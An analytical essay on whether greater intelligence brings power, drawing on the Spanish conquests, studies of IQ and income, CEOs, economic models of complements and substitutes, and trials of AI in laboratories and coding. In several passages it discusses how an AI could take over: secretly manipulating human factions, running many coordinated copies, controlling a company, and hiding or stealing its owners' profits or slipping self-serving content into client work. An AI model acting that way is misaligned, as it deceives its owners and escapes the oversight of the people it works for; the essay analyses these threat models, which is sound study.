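In Grace's 2014 reading group, Joshua Fox proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas as a case of decisive strategic advantage. He wrote that a few hundred men with better technology had conquered a large empire without reinforcements from Europe, and that it could not have been a fluke because both Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro had done it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the same comparison, saying that a country that alone possessed superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Fox's version is the closer parallel to a machine that starts with almost nothing, because a country would start with an army and an economy.

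Other participants objected that the Spaniards had taken rulers hostage and had brought diseases to which they themselves were immune. One added that the Spaniards had far more than a few hundred men, because large numbers of local rebels joined them, wrongly expecting to benefit from the victory.

The history supports these objections, especially in Mexico. Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and later took over several hundred more, who had come from Cuba to arrest him. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital with heavy losses. Smallpox then struck the city and killed the new emperor. When Cortés besieged it in 1521, tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought on his side. Pizarro's 168 men did capture the Inca ruler Atahualpa by themselves in 1532, but Atahualpa had just won a civil war, and Pizarro also found local allies afterwards.

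Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied in the thread several years later that an AI would have help from malcontents too. He said its takeover might look like a world war between human factions rather than robots fighting humans, with the AI advising one faction or secretly manipulating events, and ending up in charge. He therefore thought it fair to say that a few hundred Spaniards had conquered empires of millions.

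Kokotajlo is right that needing allies doesn't make a takeover impossible. This weakens any argument that simply compares what the AI owns with what humanity owns, because much of humanity's share belongs to people who are each other's rivals. But Cortés's reliance on allies makes his conquest evidence of what skill can do when a conflict already exists, since Tlaxcala was at war with the Aztecs before he arrived. An AI would need a similar conflict, a faction willing to rely on it, and some way to stay in control after its allies had won.

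The two conquests are also less independent than Fox suggests. Both invaders had steel, horses and the same diseases, and Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done. Looking only at the successes also leaves out failures like that of Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander whose soldiers had gone over to Cortés. He landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived. There is also no reason to think the Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they conquered. Their advantages were equipment, immunity and knowledge of other wars, so the conquests are evidence about how a small force can win, and only indirectly about what intelligence can do.

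### What made a route available

The odds engines could win because their human opponents made mistakes, and made more of them when they had less time. On the simulated network, somebody had left weaknesses in place and nobody was monitoring for attacks. The persuasive AI needed people who were willing to read long, fast replies. Cortés needed the Aztecs' enemies as allies, and disease killed people who might have stopped him.

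The side with more resources could have blocked most of these routes using what it already had. Grandmasters do better with more time on the clock, companies can repair and monitor their networks, and slowing the AI down was enough to remove its lead over the coached debaters. The Aztecs had no such remedy for smallpox, because they did not know what it was and their gold and soldiers could not make them immune.

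Greater resources therefore protect people best against dangers they understand early enough to use those resources well. A new machine would be more like the odds engine if its opponents recognised each threat and had time to respond, and more like Cortés if they were divided or met something they couldn't recognise. The AI systems in these tests all used familiar weaknesses, such as badly defended computers and hurried opponents. A superintelligence might find unfamiliar ones, but tests on today's systems cannot measure how many exist.

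## What human lives and societies show

Researchers can't study a superintelligence yet, but they can check whether more intelligent people end up richer or more powerful. On average, more intelligent people get more education, better jobs and higher incomes, and Strenze (2007) considered the overall correlation "beyond doubt". It is less clear how big the advantage is, whether it continues among the most successful people, and whether it predicts anything about a machine.

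### Income and wealth

*Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) compared the finances of 7,403 Americans in 2004 with their scores on a military aptitude test commonly used to measure intelligence. The data came from a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979. Each extra IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 more income a year, according to Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007). Someone with an IQ of 130, in the top 2% of the population, therefore earned on average about $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than someone with an IQ of 100.

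A textbook figure in Macmillan's *Smart and rich?* shows a correlation of 0.30 between scores and income. A correlation of 0 means there is no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Scores therefore account for about 9% of the variance in income, which is the square of the correlation.

Zagorsky found no clear relationship between IQ scores and net worth. People with an IQ of 105 had a higher average net worth than people with an IQ of 110, Scientific American reported. Among people with an IQ above 125, 6% had reached the limit on a credit card and 11% sometimes missed payments. Zagorsky suspected that clever people save less of what they earn, but he couldn't confirm it from this survey.

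However, he compared people in similar circumstances. If intelligence improves people's circumstances, for example by getting them through university, this comparison hides part of its effect.

Swedish records suggest that intelligence has a stronger connection with wealth. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, matched the tax records of men born between 1951 and 1975 with the intelligence tests they took for military service at about 18. A score one standard deviation higher (15 IQ points) went with roughly 22% more income from work and 80% more from interest, dividends and capital gains. Accounting for earlier savings or inheritances made little difference. The more intelligent men also earned better returns on what they owned.

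Bastani and colleagues measured income from wealth and excluded men who had none from their main estimates, so their results don't directly contradict Zagorsky's. But they make it hard to accept his broader claim that IQ has "really no relationship" to wealth. Still, 80% more investment income is a small advantage compared with the gap between an ordinary saver and a billionaire.

### Ability among top earners

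Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, asked instead how intelligent well-paid people are. They used the same kind of military test for 59,387 Swedish men and averaged each man's wages over 11 years around the age of 40. Ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above average, or an IQ of 115. The top 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them. They wrote that extreme success is "more likely driven by family resources or luck than by ability" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

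Luck can produce this pattern even if ability always helps. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which each success makes the next one more likely. Extremely skilled people do well in the model, but they are rare, and good luck can't improve their results much. Moderately skilled people are far more common, and the luckiest of them can outnumber the extremely skilled at the very top.

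Brilliance can greatly improve a person's chance of becoming powerful even if few powerful people are brilliant. Suppose, for example, that 100 people in a population of 100,000 are brilliant and that each has a 5% chance of becoming very powerful, while everyone else has a 0.1% chance. About 5 brilliant people and 100 others would become very powerful. Fewer than one in 20 of the powerful would be brilliant, even though brilliance made success 50 times more likely. Patel's remark that physicists aren't running the world is therefore weak evidence that a physicist's kind of intelligence doesn't help people gain power.

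The plateau may also be peculiar to Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, applied the same method to Finnish men. The two countries looked very similar up to about the 90th percentile of earnings. Above that, ability levelled off in Sweden but rose even faster in Finland. The top 1% of Finnish earners had an average ability score at the 80th percentile, 12 percentile points above men at the 90th percentile of earnings.

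Terviö called the difference a mystery. He wondered whether business owners in one country report more of their earnings as capital income, or whether future top earners in Sweden had tried less hard on the test. He later worked with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg on records of more than 350,000 men in each country, and they found the same steep rise in Norway. Some men with high scores earned very little, but almost none of the men with the lowest scores were top earners, according to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024).

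In all three countries, top earners are clearly more intelligent than average, but most are not extraordinarily so. These earners were men with high salaries, but few would have had fortunes like Bloomberg's or Musk's. The top 1% of the Swedish sample contained only about 590 men (Wash Park Prophet, 2023).

### Chief executives and politicians

Running a large company brings power as well as pay. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, studied nearly all the male chief executives of Swedish companies. They combined cognitive ability, height and "noncognitive" ability, all measured at age 18. Psychologists judged noncognitive ability by interviewing each military recruit about qualities such as social maturity and emotional stability. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5% of the population on this combined measure. Chief executives differed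 most from other highly skilled professionals in noncognitive ability.

An earlier version, *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2014), put large-company chief executives in the top 0.2% for pay. For every man paid that much, about 25 had traits as good as the chief executives'. These traits accounted for less than a quarter of the difference between chief executives' pay and everyone else's.

Many of the other 24 may never have wanted the job. According to Science Norway, Knüpfer and his colleagues suggested that many very intelligent people don't think the pay is worth the pressure and uncertainty. A machine that needed power to reach its goals wouldn't have that reluctance, so this evidence may understate what its ability could achieve.

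Grace reports that elected representatives are only slightly more intelligent than average. Keuschnigg and colleagues found no relationship between prestige and ability among the leading professions, which included doctors, judges, professors and members of parliament (Linköping University, 2023).

Adams and colleagues found that the three traits had only low correlations with pay among chief executives. This doesn't mean that the traits stop mattering at the top. A correlation depends on how much people differ, and chief executives have already passed through a long selection that removed most people with low scores. If ability and income have a correlation of *r* in the whole population, and ability varies only *u* times as much in a selected group, the correlation within that group is

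$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

This assumes that each point of ability still adds the same income and that luck varies as much as before. With Zagorsky's correlation of 0.30 and a group whose ability varies a third as much as the whole population's, *r'* is about 0.10. Ability would then account for only about 1% of the differences in income within the group, even though each IQ point would add as much income as it does elsewhere.

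### Alice in the Stone Age and Bob today

The society people live in affects their power much more than their test scores do. To show this, Grace imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. Much of Bob's power came from intelligence, but mostly that of Alice and the people who lived between her time and his.

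Bob also lives among people who can cooperate on a far larger scale. Alice's tribe might occasionally have met others to trade, while Bob has global banking and instant messages. How he can use these depends on what society allows. A citizen with a job has options that an unemployed foreigner lacks, and a president has many more.

Grace concludes that we shouldn't expect a machine as intelligent as one human to do much better alone than Alice did. It could read what people have put on the internet, but some knowledge isn't written down. For example, the owner of a factory benefits from all the thinking that went into its machines, even if nobody could now explain every part of the design.

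A machine twice as intelligent as anybody else would earn more and could buy a larger share of the technology that everyone else uses, but its technology would not be twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with von Neumann on the staff. Grace thinks that people who expect a slightly superhuman machine to invent fantastic weapons are confusing what one person can do with what a society can do, an error of a factor of about 100,000.

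She doesn't think this rules out a takeover. AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating, and she guesses that this could put them in an even stronger position than their individual intelligence suggests. She argues mainly against a sudden takeover by a few machines only somewhat more intelligent than people.

Alice and Bob live in very different societies but have very similar minds. Their example therefore shows how much a society can add to an ordinary human mind, but little about how much a far better mind could do in the same society. A chimpanzee living in Bob's house would have the same appliances and the same bank nearby, but could use very few of them. A mind far better than Bob's might likewise get much more out of the same libraries, markets and laboratories. One reader of Patel's post remarked that no human physicist has also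 read every book on every other subject.

### Authority, trust and national ability

Patel's account of power centers on the permissions that society gives Bob. He thinks games such as Diplomacy and Go mislead people because they are designed to reward strategic reasoning. In the real world, he argues, power depends more on having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work together. Trump is powerful because the American government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people regard that government as legitimate.

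This explains a president's power better than it explains how someone becomes president. Trump had to win the office from rivals who wanted the same authority. Patel's readers disagreed about whether more intelligence would have helped Trump. One thought that ten more IQ points would have made him much worse at gaining power, because he appeals to voters on instinct and would look weak on television if he paused to think. That may be true of Trump's style, but a machine that thought fast enough wouldn't have to pause.

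Patel also reports the economist Garett Jones's finding that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. His explanation is that intelligence benefits other people as well as its owner. More intelligent societies cooperate more, save more, and can organise the work needed to make semiconductors and space shuttles.

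The stronger correlation between countries doesn't prove Patel's explanation. Suppose that nobody's intelligence helped anyone else, and each person's income depended only on their own ability and luck. Luck would mostly cancel out in an average over ten million people, so ability would still predict income far better for countries than for individuals. Wealth can also raise test scores, since rich countries have better schools and healthier children. Better evidence for Patel's explanation would be that an extra point of average IQ raises a country's income by more than an extra point raises one person's, after accounting for the effect of wealth on test scores.

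Patel's historical example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Patel argues that Britain nevertheless benefited from having many people like Trevithick, who helped it outcompete other countries and build an empire. James Watt, who had improved an earlier kind of steam engine, retired rich. Both men were brilliant engineers, but Watt had much more help making money from his inventions. His partner, Matthew Boulton, was good at business, and Parliament had extended Watt's patent.

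A machine could be in Trevithick's position if it made discoveries and people collected the profits. Grace expects this at first, because people would own the early systems and might not grant them legal rights or pay. She adds that employers may hesitate to use machines whose values they don't understand, even for work the machines do well. A lack of authority and trust would then be an obstacle for the machines, at least until people found them too useful to do without.

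### Differences larger than any between people

Several of Patel's critics reply that all humans are so similar in intelligence that comparing them can't predict what a superintelligence would do. One asked whether the gap between a superintelligence and humans might be more like the one between humans and lions.

According to the formula for selected groups, Zagorsky's correlation would rise from 0.30 to about 0.95 if people's ability varied ten times as much, each point still added the same amount of income, and luck had no larger effect. Ability would then account for nine-tenths of the differences in income. Much greater intelligence could therefore have a very large effect even though the correlation among humans is weak.

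The human data are also compatible with superintelligence bringing only a small advantage, because nobody knows whether each additional IQ point would still be worth the same. Extending Zagorsky's linear estimate of income per IQ point by 1,000 points gives an extra $202,000 to $616,000 a year, an amount many surgeons and lawyers earn. The calculation is also close to meaningless, because an IQ score describes how someone compares with other people, and no human population contains anyone with a score that high. If human data can't predict what happens far outside the human range, they can't support a prediction of domination either.

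People who want evidence from a larger gap in intelligence usually compare humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has broadly similar parts, yet humans decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. Differences in culture alone can't explain this, since psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes and none grew up able to read a book or run a shop.

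People with brains about as large as ours lived in small groups for more than 100,000 years before anyone built a city, and for most of that time they controlled little of the world around them. Their brains let them learn from each other and build on what they learned, and most of humanity's present power came from the knowledge that accumulated over many generations. A machine could skip much of that wait by starting with humanity's written knowledge. But gaining the ability to accumulate culture may be a change that happens only once, in which case going from human to superhuman intelligence need not bring a similar jump in power.

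The pattern is less consistent among other animals. Grace observes that elephants are much more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them, and have no obvious advantage in controlling their environment. The example shows that an intelligence gap doesn't automatically produce control, though elephants have little reason to want to rule gnats.

The writer Magnus Vinding calls the comparison between chimpanzees, humans and AI deceptive in an essay title. His *When Machines Improve Machines* and a related critique argue that people's ability to achieve goals depends heavily on their tools and culture as well as their minds. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would go no faster and their power stations would produce no more energy. People could then improve the machines, but he says most engines and energy technologies already reach 15% to 40% of the maximum efficiency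 physics allows. A machine at 15% can double its efficiency fewer than three times, and one at 40% only once.

If Vinding is right, AI would compete with humans and all their machines, whereas early humans competed with chimpanzees that had little more than sticks and stones. He finds it hard to see how another agent could take control of technology that depends on so many people working together, or why it would then achieve vastly more with it.

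The limits on efficiency support Vinding's argument less than he suggests. They restrict how much work an engine can get from its fuel, but not what people use that work for. An engineer in 1900 could have calculated the best possible efficiency of a steam engine and still had no idea that electricity would one day run computers. Vinding's point about dependence is stronger, because a more intelligent machine would still need power stations, chip factories and the people who maintain them, at least at first.

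### Automated firms and copies of one mind

Patel expects automated firms to "outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways", and he thinks this is a better model than one AI outthinking the world. Such a firm would sell better products at lower prices and gain influence as Amazon did. It would keep the advantages he thinks power depends on, because customers would choose to buy from it and courts would enforce its contracts.

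One of his readers doubted that competing and thinking are so different, arguing that Amazon beats its rivals because it thinks very hard about its supply chain, its stock and where to buy land. Another reader suggested that a firm might be one of the easiest places for a superintelligence to gain power without anybody stopping it. A company can legally own property, hire people and keep secrets, so a superintelligence that controlled one could use permissions that society never meant to give a machine.

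If power comes from groups, a machine might be able to form its own group by copying itself. One reader of Patel's post argued that the copies could share memories and would communicate with each other far more easily than with people. Another argued that a superintelligence with a complicated job could create a copy for each part, and would prefer working with its copies to working with humans or other AIs because the copies would share its aims.

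This is a good reply to part of Grace's argument. Her factor of 100,000 compares one mind with the staff of the Manhattan Project, and 100,000 copies of a capable researcher would make up the difference in numbers. The copies wouldn't need years of training or have to be persuaded that the project was worthwhile.

The Manhattan Project needed uranium, reactors and enormous factories as well as scientists, and more scientists couldn't have replaced these. Copies of one mind would also share its mistakes. If a scientist has overlooked a flaw in a design, asking 1,000 identical scientists to check it may not help much, whereas someone on a human team with different training and experience might notice it. The copies could reduce this problem by studying different subjects or running different experiments, but they would then become less alike and might be harder to coordinate.

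Copies that trusted each other would still have to win the trust of banks, customers and officials. One reader thought AI would have an advantage here too because, unlike a human candidate, it could talk to every voter individually. Another replied that the people it reached would still need a way to check who had authorised it to act. The copies would also need chips and electricity, which they would struggle to pay for if their owners kept everything the copies earned.

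## Buying intelligence with money and earning money with intelligence

Rich people have had to hire clever people because they can't buy better brains for themselves. AI makes the exchange between money and intelligence more direct, because people can rent computers to run AI and sell the work it does.

Buying intelligence with money and earning money with intelligence each have their own obstacles. Without these obstacles, the sceptic would be right that intelligence resembles wealth, because a billionaire could buy any idea a superintelligence could have, and a superintelligence could earn whatever a billionaire owns.

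### From money to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that would make intelligence easy to buy. He imagines a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer. The computers used to train it could then run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human.

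If running one copy of an AI cost $10 an hour, a billion dollars would buy 100 million hours of work, about as much as 50,000 people do in a year. The buyer wouldn't have to recruit or train anybody.

The supply of chips limits how much intelligence money can buy. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, and a new factory takes years to build. If the number of chips is fixed and every buyer offers twice as much, the price doubles and nobody gets more computing power. The amount each buyer can get then depends on how their wealth compares with that of other buyers.

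Money buys more copies of a model more easily than it buys a better model. A billionaire can run a thousand copies of the best model on sale, but his rivals can buy the same model. To get a better one, he would have to fund research, which means guessing which researchers to back. A developer could also keep its best model for itself.

An AI seeking power would compete with people who had bought AI of their own. Grace points out that an AI artist would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use AI art software. She thinks an AI acting on its own would keep an advantage in quick, small tasks. Similarly, someone good at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries, but anyone can use a calculator before a large financial decision.

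### From intelligence to money

To get rich, an AI needs work that somebody will pay for, a customer willing to deal with an AI, a way to hold the payment, and the freedom to spend it.

Even excellent work may not earn much. Suppose an AI drafts contracts as well as a lawyer who charges $300 an hour, and costs $10 an hour to run. If only one firm has it, that firm can charge almost $300. If ten firms have equally good models, competition will push the price down towards $10, and most of the benefit will go to the clients. An AI that outperforms people therefore earns most when it also outperforms other AIs.

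The law generally treats software as property, so an AI can't open a bank account in its own name or sue a customer who refuses to pay. It could hold cryptocurrency, which requires only a secret key, but it would still need someone to accept the coins in return for computing power. It could also work through a company or a human partner, who might then take the money.

Ownership is the largest obstacle to an AI earning money with its intelligence. Grace expects AI systems to sell their intellectual work, for the same reason that a household takes jobs instead of trying to invent its own technology. Wages would then be an AI's main route to power. But employers pay people partly because they wouldn't work otherwise. An AI trained to do a job needs no such incentive, so its earnings may go to its owners. Grace mentions that even then, an AI writing advertisements could slip in material that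 serves its own goals while still giving the client what he asked for.

An AI can benefit from money it doesn't own. If it is profitable, its owners have a reason to buy more chips and run more copies of it, but they also decide what the copies work on. To turn profits into power of its own, the AI would have to hide or steal some of the profits, or persuade its owners to let it decide how to spend them.

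### When more thinking stops helping

If an AI controls some money, how much its intelligence achieves depends on what else the task requires. Some inputs are complements, like the nitrogen and hydrogen in the Haber process, so a shortage of either limits the output. Others are substitutes, so more of one can make up for less of the other.

Amodei points out that an air force gains little from hiring more pilots if it has run out of planes. Economists would say that the marginal return to pilots, the extra benefit from one more, is low in that case. Amodei proposes asking how much greater intelligence would help with a given task, and how soon. He lists five things that can limit or delay this benefit. The last column of the table adds what money could do about each.

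| Limit on intelligence | Example | What money could do |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells grow at their own pace | Pay for many experiments at once, but not hurry a single one |
| Lack of data | Physicists lack the measurements to choose between theories | Build a bigger particle accelerator |
| Complexity | Tiny errors ruin forecasts of chaotic systems | Very little |
| Human constraints | Clinical trials have legal requirements | Lobby for changes and compensate objectors |
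| Laws of physics | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Money can help with three of Amodei's five limits, so a superintelligence with a fortune could get past obstacles that would stop one without money. The fourth limit assumes a well-behaved AI, which would not want to break laws or harm people. A hostile AI might do either, although people would then have a reason to stop it.

Amodei rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He expects limits such as slow animal experiments to hold AI back at first, and AI to find ways around many of them later. For example, it might invent a laboratory method that replaces those experiments.

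He is most optimistic about biology. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His evidence is that a small number of people make most of them, often more than one each, and that many could have come years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

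This evidence is suggestive, but successful scientists get more money and better students, which helps them succeed again. A discovery can also look obvious afterwards when it wasn't. Biologists overlooked the great opportunity in CRISPR for decades, but we can't tell from one case how many others they are overlooking now.

### A city that needs clean water

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama is more pessimistic. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, he argues that a lack of intelligence is not the main constraint on economic growth, because growth depends on building real objects, which takes land, energy and water. Designers also have to build things, watch them fail and change them, and he doubts that any amount of intelligence could replace this process. He overstates the last point, since simulations of car crashes and aircraft wings already let engineers build fewer prototypes,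 though they still build some.

Fukuyama's best example came from an engineer at a leading AI company, who suggested in a presentation that AI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good water system looks like. But residents don't want higher bills, water workers fear for their jobs, shopkeepers don't want their streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed gangs also buy water cheaply, resell it at extortionate prices, and will use violence against anyone who interferes.

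Fukuyama concludes that a superintelligent machine might understand these problems but couldn't overcome them. Money could solve several of them. A rich donor could subsidise the bills, retrain the workers and compensate the shopkeepers, though the police would have to deal with the gangs. A clever planner might also avoid some of the opposition, for example by finding a cheap way to purify water in each home without digging up the streets. Fukuyama's example is good evidence that a better design for the same water system wouldn't be enough, but weaker evidence that no other plan would work.

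### Two possible worlds

A small calculation shows how much depends on whether intelligence and material resources are complements or substitutes. Let *K* stand for material resources such as machines, land and laboratories, and *L* for intelligence. In the first world, where they are complements, output is

$$Y = \frac{2KL}{K+L}$$

In the second, where they are substitutes, it is

$$Y = \left(0.5\sqrt{K} + 0.5\sqrt{L}\right)^2$$

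Both formulas give an output of 1 when *K* and *L* are both 1. The table shows what happens if *K* stays at 1 and intelligence increases.

| Intelligence (*L*) | Output if complements | Output if substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 266 |

In the first world, output stays below 2 however intelligent the agent becomes, while in the second it can grow without limit. Economists measure this difference with the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input can replace another. It is 0.5 in the first formula and 2 in the second. In formulas of this type, output has a ceiling whenever the elasticity is below 1.

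Both formulas treat intelligence and resources alike, so the same ceiling limits what money can produce without intelligence. In the first world, somebody with 1,000 units of resources and 1 of intelligence also produces only 1.998. Jeff Bezos would be in this position if he tried to buy a cure for cancer without knowing whom to believe.

Intelligence is also more valuable to people who already have resources that complement it. In the first world, raising *L* from 1 to 10 adds 0.82 to the output of an agent with one unit of resources, but 8.18 to the output of an agent with ten. An AI would therefore be worth far more to a company with factories than to a lone programmer, and a poor AI would have a strong reason to work with someone rich.

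People who disagree about superintelligence often disagree about whether intelligence can substitute for physical work. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) divides the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers work people could do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers work that requires someone to be there, such as surgery and classroom teaching. In the paper's main model, the two sectors are complements, so the benefits of more AI level off. If they were substitutes, output could keep growing as AI did.

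The elasticity comes from research on labour and machinery in manufacturing, which is a reasonable starting point but weak evidence about a superintelligence. A formula with a fixed elasticity also assumes that nobody discovers a different way to do the job. Thinking can't replace a heart surgeon's hands during an operation, but a drug that prevented the disease would make the operation unnecessary. Similarly, farmers relied on natural deposits of nitrogen, such as the nitrates mined in Chile, until the Haber process allowed chemists to make fertiliser using nitrogen from the air.

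New methods usually need material resources of their own. The Haber process required enormous factories, and a heart drug would require years of trials. An intelligent agent can replace a scarce input with a more plentiful one, but it still has to acquire the replacement.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how far AI can make up for a lack of practical skill. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped biology laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to a group that could use only the internet. Participants received safety training but no instruction in how to do the work.

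The main test was whether participants could grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus. Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% would succeed with AI and 18.8% without it.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

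Some of the results suggest that practical skill limited what AI could add. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

The AI also wasn't always intelligent enough. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and beginners would have had trouble noticing. A better model could correct those errors even if nobody's manual skills improved. The trial therefore can't show how much of the difficulty would remain with a superintelligence, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that leading AI could do.

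A superintelligence with money could also hire experienced technicians instead of beginners. The participants already had a stocked laboratory and received hourly pay, which a machine without money could not have provided. The trial is good evidence that expert advice on a screen doesn't quickly turn a beginner into a laboratory scientist, but this limits a machine only if beginners are the best help it can get.

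### More code than software

Programming should be an easier test for AI, because nearly all of the work happens on computers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared how their output changed.

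The table shows the effects of autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and of agents, which write code while a developer supervises. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a set of changes submitted for review, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Output | Increase with autocomplete | Increase with supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
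| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Adding autonomous agents, which can work without supervision, brought the total increase in commits to 180%, but projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. Comparing commits with releases is slightly unfair, because the autonomous agents could not publish releases themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases did.

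Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. New apps became more common overall, but their total use in the first three months after release did not rise in any of the four.

They explain the pattern with a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the stage before with more work, such as reviewing or testing. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the earlier output and the human effort at each stage, which makes the two even stronger complements than in the first world above. If the earlier output grows without limit while the human effort stays the same, the most that a stage's output can be multiplied by is

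$$(1-\theta)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here σ is the elasticity and θ measures how strongly the stage's output initially responds to the earlier output. If θ is 0.5, a 1% increase in code initially raises the next stage's output by about 0.5%. The ceiling is then 2 with an elasticity of 0.5, as in the worked example, and 1.26 with an elasticity of 0.25. If the stage depended more on the code, with θ at 0.8, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.25 would be 1.71.

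These estimates may be too high because developers chose when to adopt the tools, and they may have done so when they were about to be busy. Demirer and colleagues checked this with Docker, a programming tool that doesn't use AI, and found that people who adopted it made 23% more commits. The increase with AI agents was much larger, but part of it may have a similar cause. AI also tends to write longer code than people do, so the number of lines exaggerates how much useful work it does. The study also leaves out much of the software that companies write for their own use.

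The ceiling exists because people still have to work on the code at later stages. A much stronger AI that could reliably review, test and publish its own code would remove that limit, so the estimate of 0.25 describes today's tools working with today's programmers.

Users are harder to replace, because no AI can add hours to their day. But an AI could get rich without increasing the total use of apps, by making a better app and taking customers from its competitors. The marketplace results therefore suggest a limit on the total gain from more software, and a weaker limit on how much one superior developer could gain.

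### Capital after human labour

People sometimes assume that money will stop mattering once AI can do all human work. There is a good argument for the opposite conclusion, which uses "capital" to mean machines and buildings as well as the money that pays for them:

1. Money is bad at buying talent today, because talented people are rare, hard to recognise, and often devoted to projects of their own.
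2. AI can be copied, so once one system proves to be a brilliant researcher, anyone who can pay for the chips can employ it.
3. Money will therefore buy results more reliably than it does now.
4. People who have only their labour to sell will lose their income and most of their bargaining power.
5. So whoever owns capital when AI takes over the work will keep a lasting advantage.

Money has not always been able to buy the ability needed to solve a problem. The US War Department gave Samuel Langley $50,000 to build an aeroplane, which crashed into the Potomac in December 1903. Nine days later, the Wright brothers flew one they had paid for with the profits from their bicycle business. In a world of automated labour, Langley could have bought engineers as good as the Wrights, and more of them than the brothers could afford.

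The fourth step also matters for politics. Governments need educated workers and taxpayers, soldiers can refuse orders, and a strike can shut down a railway. If machines did all of this work, rulers would have less reason to care what people wanted. An ambitious outsider would also find it harder to get rich, because investors could pay for AI to run hundreds of new companies without human founders.

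This may happen later than the argument implies. Amodei expects people to remain useful for some time even if AI does 90% of a job, because the remaining 10% becomes more valuable and expands to keep nearly everyone employed. In Kording and Marinescu's model, workers displaced from the intelligence sector move into physical work, and wages can rise or fall depending on how fast AI grows and how easily its output replaces physical goods and services. Both replies depend on there being work that machines can't do cheaply, so they stop applying if robots become good enough.

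A deeper objection is that the argument assumes property rights will survive the change. If machines replaced the courts, police and managers who uphold a shareholder's claim, the shareholder would depend on the machines, or on whoever controlled them, to uphold it. Amodei himself thinks that once AI is cheap and broadly effective, "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". One possibility he mentions is a capitalist economy of AI systems that distributes resources to humans according to values ultimately derived from human ones. A fortune from before the change might be worth little in such an economy.

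Defenders of the argument can reply that governments have rarely taken much from the rich peacefully. Large fortunes have shrunk mostly in wars, revolutions, plagues and the collapse of states. Defenders can also argue that the owners of AI would have the best machines to help them in any dispute over property, though this assumes that the machines would obey their owners.

The argument is stronger as a claim about capital than as a claim about today's capitalists. Chips, factories and power stations would almost certainly matter more in an economy where machines did all the work, but their legal owners might not decide how they were used. An owner who let an AI run his companies and couldn't understand its accounts would still be rich on paper, but he would control the companies only as long as the AI followed his instructions or other people could make it do so.

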